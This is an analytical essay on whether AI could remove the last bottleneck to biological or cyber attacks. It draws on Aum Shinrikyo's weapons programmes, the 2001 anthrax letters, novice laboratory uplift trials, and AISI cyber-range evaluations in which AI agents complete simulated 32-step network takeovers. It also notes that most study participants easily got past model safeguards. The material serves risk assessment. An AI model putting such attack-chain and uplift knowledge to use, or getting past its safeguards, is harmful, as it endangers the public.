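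Danzig and colleagues give five possible reasons for the botulinum failure, ranging from unsuitable starting bacteria to a product that was too weak on release, and suspect that several applied. The anthrax failure is more likely to have a single explanation, which is that the cult had a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Endo believed he could make it dangerous, but genetic analysis of what the cult sprayed suggests that he failed. The sprayers also kept breaking down.

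The political scientist Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, calls the cult's failure "over determined" in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, because other obstacles stood behind each one that stopped it. Even with a dangerous strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and their crude spraying would have sickened few other people. Bleek thinks obtaining the agent is probably the greatest hurdle in biological terrorism and delivering it is another serious one. If he is right, Aum never came close to facing a last bottleneck, and help with its hardest step would only have brought it to the next obstacle.

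The cult also had trouble finding out why it was failing. Endo blamed the sprayers, while others suspected the bacteria. Each time, the cult started mass production before confirming that the product worked. Its dozens of releases in 1990 were therefore not independent attempts, and they resemble the earlier example of an attacker who fails every time for the same reason.

### Partial success in chemistry

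The cult got much further with chemical weapons. In 1993 Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist with a master's degree who worked mainly from published literature, took about a month to make a small amount of the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring 200, although the judges it was trying to kill survived. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed at least 13 people and sent about 6,000 to hospital, probably a few hundred of them with serious injuries.

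Even so, the chemical programme repeatedly ran into technical problems. The cult built a factory meant to make 70 tonnes of sarin. The United Nations put its cost at $30 million, and about 100 members worked on it. Only three of the factory's five production stages ever worked properly, so all the sarin the cult used came from a laboratory. A lorry that members had converted for spraying caught fire during an attack.

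The police affected the outcome too, though they acted late. In January 1995, newspapers reported traces of sarin compounds near the cult's buildings, and members destroyed their stocks because they expected a raid. When another raid looked imminent in March, they hurriedly made a new batch for the subway attack, and this sarin was about half as pure as that used in Matsumoto. Danzig and colleagues believe that the attack could otherwise have killed many more people. They conclude that police pressure disrupted the cult's work but did not deter it from pursuing the weapons.

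The study gives several reasons why chemistry was easier. A chemist can check quickly whether a product is potent, while a biologist may need long and uncertain tests. Written instructions also take a chemist further. At the study's launch, reported in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said that a trained person making chemical weapons can "follow the recipe", while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". But Tsuchiya, the chemist, was also much better at his job than Endo, the biologist, who had trained on viruses and was working with bacteria. With only one chemist and one biologist to compare, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the field and how much from the person.

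### Tacit knowledge and organisation

The "hands-on feel" is tacit knowledge, skill that written instructions do not fully convey. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* explains that the steps of biological work are often easy to understand, but each requires dozens of small judgements that scientists learn through repetition and mentoring. Someone working alone in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to understand why a culture had died, or might never find out.

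*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) makes the fullest historical case for the importance of such knowledge, drawing on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Living organisms react to small differences in handling and behave unpredictably, so specialised knowledge matters more than for many other weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that biological weapons programmes were slow and expensive, and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Good science was evidently not enough, as the chapter on the American programme is titled "scientific progress, operational failure" and the one on the Soviet programme "failed integration".

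Poor organisation and management caused difficulties in even the most capable programmes, according to *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015), a review of the book that mentions its Soviet and Iraqi material. In an article on the same subject in *International Security*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same constraints in South Africa's smaller programme and in Aum, and adds that secrecy makes them worse because people in a covert programme cannot share knowledge freely.

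Aum had all of these problems. To protect its secrets, it gave most of the weapons work to a small circle of trusted leaders. As a result, it could not recruit the specialists it needed, and it put Endo, a virologist, in charge of its work on bacteria. Endo's high rank, which he owed largely to his religious standing and fundraising, kept his programme going despite its failures. Tsuchiya ranked low and said his superiors forced him to use a worse production method than the one he preferred. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the cult's nuclear and chemical projects, similarly blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership.

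Bad management and a lack of practical skill are difficult to represent in an attack chain because they lower the chance of success at every step. An analyst who lists only the technical steps, and estimates each from what a competent laboratory can do, will overestimate a group like Aum. Lack of skill is also one of the shared causes described earlier whose removal could make risk jump. The laboratory trials in the next section address whether AI can supply that skill. An AI model could at least have given Aum a second opinion without the cult having to bring in another recruit who might talk, but it could not have stopped the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, from demanding attacks before his followers were ready.

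The experience of states may make weapons look harder for terrorists to build than they are. Adalja points out that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is writing about large-scale weapons and doesn't claim that they are impossible to make. An army wants a weapon that it can store for years and rely on in battle, while a terrorist may be satisfied with one crude release. But states could hire whole institutes of scientists and didn't have to hide from their own police.

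People have also drawn different lessons from Aum's persistence. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) treats the cult's failure as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is very difficult, since the cult had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Danzig and colleagues think the cult's trial and error was starting to work. It redesigned its equipment after breakdowns and moved from biology to chemistry, and one of its doctors thought it would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. Both readings can be true, because a group can succeed at a very difficult project if it keeps trying and nobody stops it.

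### The 2001 anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax at an American army research institute. He died in 2008, before any court could test the case against him.

If the FBI was right, the sender already had almost everything that Aum lacked, including a dangerous strain, years of practice and an equipped laboratory. He also avoided the trade-off between secrecy and skill that had hampered the cult, because handling anthrax was part of his job. Most of the steps were already easy for someone in that position. Such people usually don't attack the public because they don't want to. Amodei fears that AI will break this link between ability and restraint.

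The letters are good evidence that one trained person can complete a chain that ends in deaths, but much weaker evidence that one person could kill thousands. Post is a limited means of delivery, and nobody knows whether another hard step prevented a larger attack or the sender did not want one. The chain was complete if success means killing anyone at all, but not if it means mass death.

### Hard to do, or rarely tried

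Biological attacks could be rare because they are hard or because few people try. Olvera stresses the difficulty, while David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, points to motive, telling Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The difficulty may also deter some people who want to attack, because they expect to fail.

The difference matters a great deal for forecasting how AI would affect attacks. The invented figures below show three ways attacks could be rare, and what would happen if a new tool raised the chance of success to 50%.

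| Why attacks are rare | Attempts now | Chance each succeeds now | Successes now | Successes with the new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many try, but it is hard | One a year | 1% | One in 100 years | One in 2 years |
| It is feasible, but few want to | One in 50 years | 50% | One in 100 years | One in 100 years |
| It is hard, which puts people off | One in 50 years | 1% | One in 5,000 years | One in 2 years, if attempts rise to one a year |

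In the first case, the last-bottleneck argument works as usually stated. In the second, AI changes nothing, because the hard step was never what limited attacks. The rise is largest in the third case, at 2,500-fold, because each attempt is 50 times as likely to succeed and 50 times as many people try once the difficulty no longer deters them.

The first row implies about a hundred failed attempts per century. Bleek counts only two known efforts by non-state groups to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum's and the 2001 letters. That favours the rows with few attempts, although the count must omit some failures. Aum's 1990 releases went unnoticed, and the authorities did not test samples from its 1993 anthrax spraying until after the subway attack. If the cult had disbanded in 1994, its biological programme might still be unknown.

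The scenarios in the second and third rows would leave the same thin record, but their forecasts with the new tool differ by a factor of 50. One way to distinguish them might be to see whether attacks increase as more people acquire the skills. Transformer notes that more people have advanced biological training now than 25 years ago, yet the 2001 letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. This is weak evidence of a lack of motive. If one such attack happened every 25 years on average and the number of skilled people then doubled, there would still be about a 14% chance of no further attack in the next 25 years.

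Aum's behaviour gives some support to the idea that expecting to fail deters people. By August 1993, after repeated failures with biological weapons, Asahara was prioritising chemical weapons. By Bleek's account, he decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into a dead end. According to the Japanese edition of Danzig's study, he believed the opposite, that the warnings were meant to discourage terrorists from trying. A group that drops a weapon because its attempts keep failing might well return to it if a new tool made success look likely.

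But the cult rarely weighed its chances carefully. It chose botulinum toxin after Asahara asked which poison was the strongest. Its leaders kept going despite accidents, trying botulinum again in 1993, 1994 and 1995. For people like this, an easier chain would make each attempt more likely to succeed but would barely change the number of attempts. Any extra attempts would have to come from more cautious people, who are missing from the historical record because they never started. Righetti allows for them by assuming that the share of less trained people who would try doubles once AI can help, while the share among biology PhDs stays the same.

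If difficulty deters people, a developer cannot treat the difficulty of an attack and the rarity of attempts as independent layers of safety. The same barrier would hold down both the number of attempts and their chance of success, so removing it would raise both. Counting attempts would also give little warning, because would-be attackers would stay inactive until success looked likely.

### What two attempts can establish

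Neither of the two non-state efforts that Bleek counts achieved mass killing with a biological weapon. If each attempt had a 78% chance of success, two independent attempts would still both fail about 5% of the time, so the usual statistical test can rule out only chances above 78%. Aum's releases probably failed for a shared reason, so it would be a mistake to count 20 of them as separate attempts, which would lower the limit to about 14%.

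We can learn even less from these cases about individual steps. Aum, for example, apparently never had a dangerous biological agent. Bleek judges that delivery would have failed as well, and the cult's leaking sprayers are a good reason to expect this, but its attacks did not test it. Nor did they test the claim that Aum would have killed thousands with the right strain.

Accounts of even well-studied cases can change. Danzig and colleagues had years of hindsight and cooperative insiders, but in a later edition they withdrew their conclusion that the cult's factory methods had produced a little sarin. Known cases are also a biased sample. Investigators find groups that kill someone, talk too much or draw complaints about smells, while a careful group that gave up early would leave little trace.

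All of these attempts predate modern AI, and other conditions have changed too. Danzig and colleagues judged in 2012 that tighter controls and more alert police had made some stages harder since the 1990s. A few cases can still rule out sweeping claims. Aum's failures contradict the idea that anyone with enough money and a library can make a biological weapon, and the 2001 letters, if the FBI identified the right man, contradict the idea that it always takes a team. Neither case can show how Endo would have done with a patient expert adviser, or how a novice would do with one today.

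## Trials of AI help for laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI help for beginners doing laboratory work, run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous biological answers.

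Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless. The laboratory was fully equipped, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a measurement exercise. The main result was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, so failing any one of them meant failing overall, as in an attack chain.

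Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

Some results suggest that the models helped participants make progress. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group. These results overlap heavily, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate findings would be. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed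 statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 86%.

### What the trial could have detected

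Suppose that AI had multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of the three core tasks, and that the gains had multiplied together:

$$1.42^3 \approx 2.9$$

The share of people completing the sequence would have risen from 6.6% to about 19%, which means 14 or 15 people in the AI group would have completed it instead of four. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, and this rise would slightly more than triple them. The ratio of the two shares, 2.9, also lies just outside the confidence interval. Such a large gain is therefore unlikely, although the trial doesn't rule it out.

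The gains probably would not have multiplied in full anyway. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the chance of completing the sequence as the product of the chances at each task, but this works only if each chance is measured among people who succeeded at the previous tasks. In the internet group, 55% of people succeeded at cell culture, 18% at cloning and 12% at virus production. Multiplying these rates gives 1.2%, or about one of the group's 76 people, but five people completed all three tasks.

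Participants who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others, which limits how far gains can compound. If everyone who could do the hardest task could also do the other two, a 1.42-fold gain at each task would multiply the success rate for the whole sequence by only 1.42. Hong and colleagues' model allows for differences in skill between participants and estimates a 1.32-fold gain for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

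The trial was unlikely to detect a gain of that size, which would have meant one or two extra people completing the sequence. It had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. For an 80% chance of detecting a 1.32-fold gain from this baseline, Active Site would have needed nearly 2,000 people in each group.

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than its designers expected. They assumed that 58.5% of people without AI would manage cloning, but 18% did. They also assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which was also too high. Anyone who claims that only one hard step is left in a biological attack has to make similar judgements about difficulty, usually without a trial to check them.

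The published rates are enough to calculate each task's conditional success rate. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production, but they could do the cloning separately, so cloning is last in the table.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) |
| Virus production, among those who passed cell culture | 9 of 42 (21%) | 14 of 53 (26%) |
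| Molecular cloning, among those who passed both | 5 of 9 (56%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| All three | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |

The AI group was ahead until the cloning step. So few people were left by then that the loss of that lead could easily be chance, but there is other evidence that the models gave poor help with cloning.

In the internet group, one novice in 15 completed all three tasks using only search engines and videos. So this part of the work was hard but not nearly impossible for someone with an equipped laboratory. AI that guaranteed success at all three tasks would raise the average novice's chance about 15-fold, much less than the 95-fold jump in the earlier example of a last bottleneck. The real work would be harder than these simplified tasks, which would leave more room for a jump.

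### Wrong advice as well as missing skill

Cloning required participants to choose the right DNA fragments and materials, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often got these choices wrong. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but both groups made correct requests at about the same rate. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

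SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts in *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?* (2026). According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

The results for individual tasks support the same conclusion. AI's clearest benefit was in cell culture, which takes sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy. It brought no measurable gain in cloning, where participants relied on the models to analyse sequences. If a lack of practical skill had been the whole problem, as the history of state weapons programmes might suggest, AI should instead have helped most with the desk work and least with the handwork. More than half of the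 people without AI also managed cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so videos may convey some of the skill that written instructions leave out.

Practical skill still matters, and four hours a day for eight weeks is not long to acquire it. But wrong advice is a less durable barrier than lack of skill, because a better model could remove it without the novice learning anything. Torres told Hindustan Times that newer models seem less likely to produce plausible but wrong sequences. If wrong advice stopped most of the AI group, the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date.

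The product rule suggests how quickly that could happen. If a task depends on ten separate pieces of advice all being right, a model that is right 80% of the time gets a user through it 11% of the time, while one that is right 95% of the time does so 60% of the time. Participants in the trial could notice a failure and try again, so their success probably rises less steeply with the model's accuracy.

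Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. In the trial, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models were less helpful than they had first believed, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

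### Is troubleshooting the last bottleneck?

One version of the last-bottleneck argument concerns troubleshooting, the ability to work out why an experiment failed and what to change. Written methods for much of the laboratory work are already public, and equipment is getting cheaper. On this view, novices now lack only an experienced colleague who can diagnose a failed experiment, and AI will soon fill that role.

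The main evidence that it can is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult troubleshooting questions. Hindustan Times reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. The models used in the Active Site trial already did well on this test. They included OpenAI's o3, which did better than nearly all the experts.

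About one in 20 novices in the AI group completed the tasks. If troubleshooting had been all they lacked, and the models had supplied it, most of them should have succeeded. So either the novices faced other hard steps, or a model that answers troubleshooting questions well doesn't necessarily make a novice good at troubleshooting.

The trial offers some support for both explanations. The cloning errors came largely from choosing the wrong sequences and materials at the start, before any experiment had failed and needed diagnosing. In the written test, an expert has already noticed that something is wrong, decided which details matter and described them in technical language. In a laboratory, the novice has to do all of that before the model can help. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work on the platforms where Active Site could count uploads.

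The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another model's results on the text-only part of the test, likewise describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

Troubleshooting could still be the last bottleneck for people the trial excluded by design, such as a biology graduate who works competently at the bench but has no senior colleague to ask. Such a person might need exactly the help these models offer.

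### Large gains on paper

Other studies, done on paper or on computers, have found much larger gains for people with AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on several sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

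The newsletter article *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got roughly five in six questions wrong. (These rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4 rather than 4.16.) The result is consistent with novices knowing much more with AI but still being unable to complete a project that needs many right answers in a row.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, below the threshold of five times that Anthropic had set for serious concern. Anthropic judged the risk acceptable but could not rule out that the model needed the stronger protections mentioned earlier. The threshold is hard to interpret because, as the research organisation Epoch AI noted, the internet group scored 25%, and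 five times that would be 125%.

| What the study measured | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based biology problems | 5% | 17% | 4.2 (reported) |
| Written plans, Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% (implied) | 2.5 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.5 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.2 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

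The studies used different people, tasks and models, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. The first two rows are scores for written work, while the others are shares of people who succeeded at a physical task. A plan that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to work. In an earlier Anthropic exercise, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

The results at the top and bottom of the table are consistent with each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of novices can write a workable plan and 5% of those can carry it out. About 1.3% succeed. If AI raises the first figure to 63% and leaves the second unchanged, 3.2% succeed. Success becomes two and a half times as likely, the same proportional gain as in planning. In a trial with 77 people in each group, that would mean about one success without AI and two or three with it, a difference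 too small to distinguish from chance.

Novices may also not get the full benefit of a model's abilities. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half of what the latest models scored alone. Some of that gap may come from differences between the models, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often beat novices with AI help. Most of these novices (83%) tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. They may have rejected good answers as well as bad ones.

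This loss makes the current danger smaller than the models' own scores suggest, but novices could become more capable without any new model, by learning to use the existing ones better. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot stop that. Hosted models may also offer less protection than their developers hope, since 90% of the people with AI in the Scale AI study reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards.

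Newer written tests have some of the same limits. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asks models to plan DNA assembly and checks the plans in a simulator, but acknowledges that it does not measure whether the plans improve results in a real laboratory. The simulator also reports only the first error that would block a plan, so the result can't show whether the plan would work once a better model fixed that error or would fail at the next step.

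### Newer models, trained users and robots

As far as public sources show, nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Hindustan Times reported in May that Active Site plans to publish a follow-up later in the year. Hong and colleagues say earlier hands-on studies were rare, and were very small, short or both. One of them, by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), had about ten participants and found a small benefit that was not statistically significant. The best evidence on whether and how much AI helps novices in the laboratory therefore comes from one trial of models that are more than a year old.

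Luca Righetti, whose model of bioterrorism appeared earlier, was a senior author of the Active Site trial. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, he writes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. He suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests still predict laboratory results. Finding people who can run a trial is a bigger obstacle than cost, he says. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, between the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions.

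Righetti's proposal assumes that a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after a bad result, and that a few months of higher risk are tolerable in the meantime. He notes that this reasoning does not hold for irreversible releases. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to come before publication, and developers typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

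No laboratory trial appears to have tested AI help for trained biologists either. They could gain more than novices, by Kremer's reasoning. Torres thinks the novice trial should ease concern about people without a scientific background. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees might have a better chance of benefiting. In Anthropic's written tests, biologists with PhDs worked faster and produced better plans for complex virology experiments with its models than with the internet alone, but every plan contained an error that would have made it fail.

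Laboratory robots may let some people avoid the handwork altogether. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a model that wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. When the instructions didn't run, researchers showed the model the error messages, and it corrected the instructions. The assembly then succeeded in all three attempts. That result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and the test included no novices or comparison group. But the results show that a model can get one kind of bench work done without a person's manual skill, provided that someone has the robot and can set it up. That would be a way around a tacit-knowledge barrier, and a trial in which novices do everything by hand would not detect it.

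### What harmless stand-ins leave untested

Active Site used safe materials because using real ones would have been dangerous and probably illegal. It also left out everything that came before the laboratory work, such as finding a supplier, paying for equipment and setting up a laboratory. Participants did the core tasks as separate exercises rather than as one project. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show whether a novice could establish a working laboratory or carry out the whole process.

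The participants also worked openly in a professional laboratory, with safety staff watching. A failed attempt lost them only time, whereas a failure can end a secret project, so the trial is a poor guide to the value of avoiding mistakes. People who succeeded at cell culture took a median of three attempts with AI and four without. If each failure had a 20% chance of ending the project, someone who fails twice before succeeding would have a 64% chance of getting that far, and someone who fails three times would have a 51% chance. The final success rate in a trial with unlimited attempts does not reflect that difference.

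The artificial conditions could also have made the participants look less capable than a real attacker. They weren't allowed to study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, and they had at most 156 hours. A determined person might spend years on a project and pay someone to do the parts they find hard. The participants were paid and attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but they had no strong personal reason to want a virus.

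The trial used a harmless virus, so its results are weak evidence about dangerous ones. Active Site acknowledges that the virus it chose is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. Hindustan Times notes that published experiments have not shown whether AI can help people make disease-causing organisms, or keep up production for long enough to make a weapon at scale. The trial also did not test delivery, so a novice who completed all its tasks would still have had several stages of an attack left to complete.

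Researchers could not fill all of these gaps even with unlimited money, because making the components of a biological weapon to measure AI's help would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. They can test more of the chain with safe substitutes, for instance by having participants equip a laboratory or combine the tasks. But someone still has to judge how much a laboratory result changes the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

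## AI agents on simulated network attacks

Researchers cannot run a complete biological attack as an experiment, but they can have a model attempt a whole cyberattack without doing damage on a simulated network, called a cyber range. The best-measured example is "The Last Ones", which Britain's AISI designed as a 32-step attack on a small company. The range has about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with access to the network and has to get from reconnaissance to full control. It works alone, with a fixed number of tokens for everything it reads and writes.

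AISI's researchers, Folkerts and colleagues, published the first results in March 2026 in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. They tested seven models released over 18 months, and none finished. The best single run completed 22 steps, equivalent to roughly six of the 14 hours they thought a human expert would need for the whole range. (AISI later put the total at 20 hours.)

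The first completions came a month later. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model finished in three of ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that a later version of the same model finished in six of ten runs.

| Model | Tokens per run | Runs | Average steps | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
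| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 10 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 10 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100 million | 5 | about 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | 10 | about 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint (April 2026) | 100 million | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May 2026) | 100 million | 10 | not given | 6 |

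These rows are easy to mix up. Anterola and colleagues report 15 failed runs for Opus 4.5, but AISI took only five of them to 100 million tokens. They also list the newer Mythos checkpoint's six completions beside the earlier checkpoint's average of 22 steps. An analyst who assumed both figures came from the same ten runs would calculate that the four failures averaged seven steps, and might wrongly infer a bottleneck at step 7.

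### Steady progress or a jump

With 100 million tokens, the average rose from 11 steps in November to 16 in February and 22 in April, which looks like fairly steady improvement. Completions rose from none to three in ten, then six in ten. This is the pattern Schaeffer and colleagues would expect from an all-or-nothing score.

But the three completed runs account for roughly four-fifths of the rise in the average. Opus 4.6's ten runs total about 160 steps, and the earlier Mythos checkpoint's ten total about 220. The three completed runs contributed 96 of those 220, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. The change was therefore more abrupt than the averages suggest, since most runs still stopped about where the older model's had and a few reached the end.

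Ten runs are very few, though. If Opus 4.6 and the earlier Mythos checkpoint were equally likely to finish, Mythos would still get all three completions about one time in ten. The newer checkpoint's six completions are much stronger evidence of a real difference from Opus 4.6, since chance alone would produce that result only about once in 185 times. The increase from three to six between the two Mythos checkpoints could easily be chance.

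GPT-5.5's performance makes it less likely that April's results were luck. OpenAI released the model 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it finished the range in two of ten runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's post in May reported three of ten. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities.

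The change was smaller on tests of separate skills. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 69%, compared with 52% for GPT-5.4. A moderate gain in individual skills can produce a large gain in completed chains, as the earlier 32-step calculation showed.

People who study the trend disagree about whether April's results departed from it. AISI measures the length of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a human would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend implied, and AISI says it is unclear whether their results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its tests may not be able to settle the question, because the longest task takes 12 hours and both models succeed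 at nearly all the long ones.

By contrast, *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models do "not reflect a sudden jump" but are in line with long-term trends. It cites an early 2025 forecast that scores on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year, which proved roughly right. That is reasonable evidence that coding ability improved predictably, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted when a model would first finish a 32-step attack.

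### Where the runs stop

A simple way to look for a bottleneck is to work out what the results would be if there were none. Suppose every step is equally reliable and a run ends at its first failure. Three completions in ten then imply

$$p = 0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.963$$

or about 96% reliability per step. The average number of steps completed would be

$$\sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p} \approx 18$$

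The earlier Mythos checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps per run and finished only three in ten runs. If every step were equally hard, a model with that completion rate would have averaged fewer steps, so its failures must have come disproportionately late in the attack.

The same calculation can also estimate expected completions from the average. By July 2026, it could be tried on more models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives results for Moonshot's open-weight model and the best American models. GPT-5.5's average comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

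| Model | Average steps | Completions expected in ten runs if all steps were equally hard | Actual completions | Average steps in the unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 (first report) | 22 | 4.6 | 2 | 20 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 22 | 4.6 | 3 | 18 |
| Best American models, July | 28.5 | 8.0 | 6 and 7 | 20 to 23 |

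(The last row assumes that the models with six and seven completions are the ones that averaged 28.5 steps.)

Every model finished less often than expected from its average. If all steps were equally hard, the first four models would have completed about 14 of their combined 40 runs, but they completed six. A shortfall that large would happen by chance roughly 1% of the time.

So some steps are harder than others, which fits the estimates of how long a human expert would take. If the first 22 steps take an expert six of the 14 hours, the last ten take eight, or about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for each earlier step. Also, if all steps were equally hard and runs averaged 16 steps, about a third of Opus 4.6's long runs should have gone beyond step 22, but none of the runs in the March paper did.

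It is less clear that a single step was the bottleneck. The seven unfinished Mythos runs stopped around step 19 on average. One step there could have stopped them all, or some could have stopped at step 11 and others at step 22, and there is evidence of difficulty at both of those steps. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It had reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, so it matched the leading models early in the chain but was much worse in the middle.

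The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart of the range, which marks nine milestones ending with takeover of the whole network. Anterola and colleagues report that Folkerts and colleagues identified two bottlenecks, lateral movement (getting from one machine to others) and exfiltration (getting data out). The range therefore seems to have had at least two hard stretches, which successive models got through at different times. That fits several barriers better than one last bottleneck, although completions did rise quickly once models could pass the later stretch.

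AISI warns that where a model stalls doesn't show why it stalled. The model may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may have lost track of a long plan by the time it gets there. The cause matters for forecasting because better planning would help at every hard step at once, as supplying the missing adviser would in the earlier example, where all five steps were hard for the same reason.
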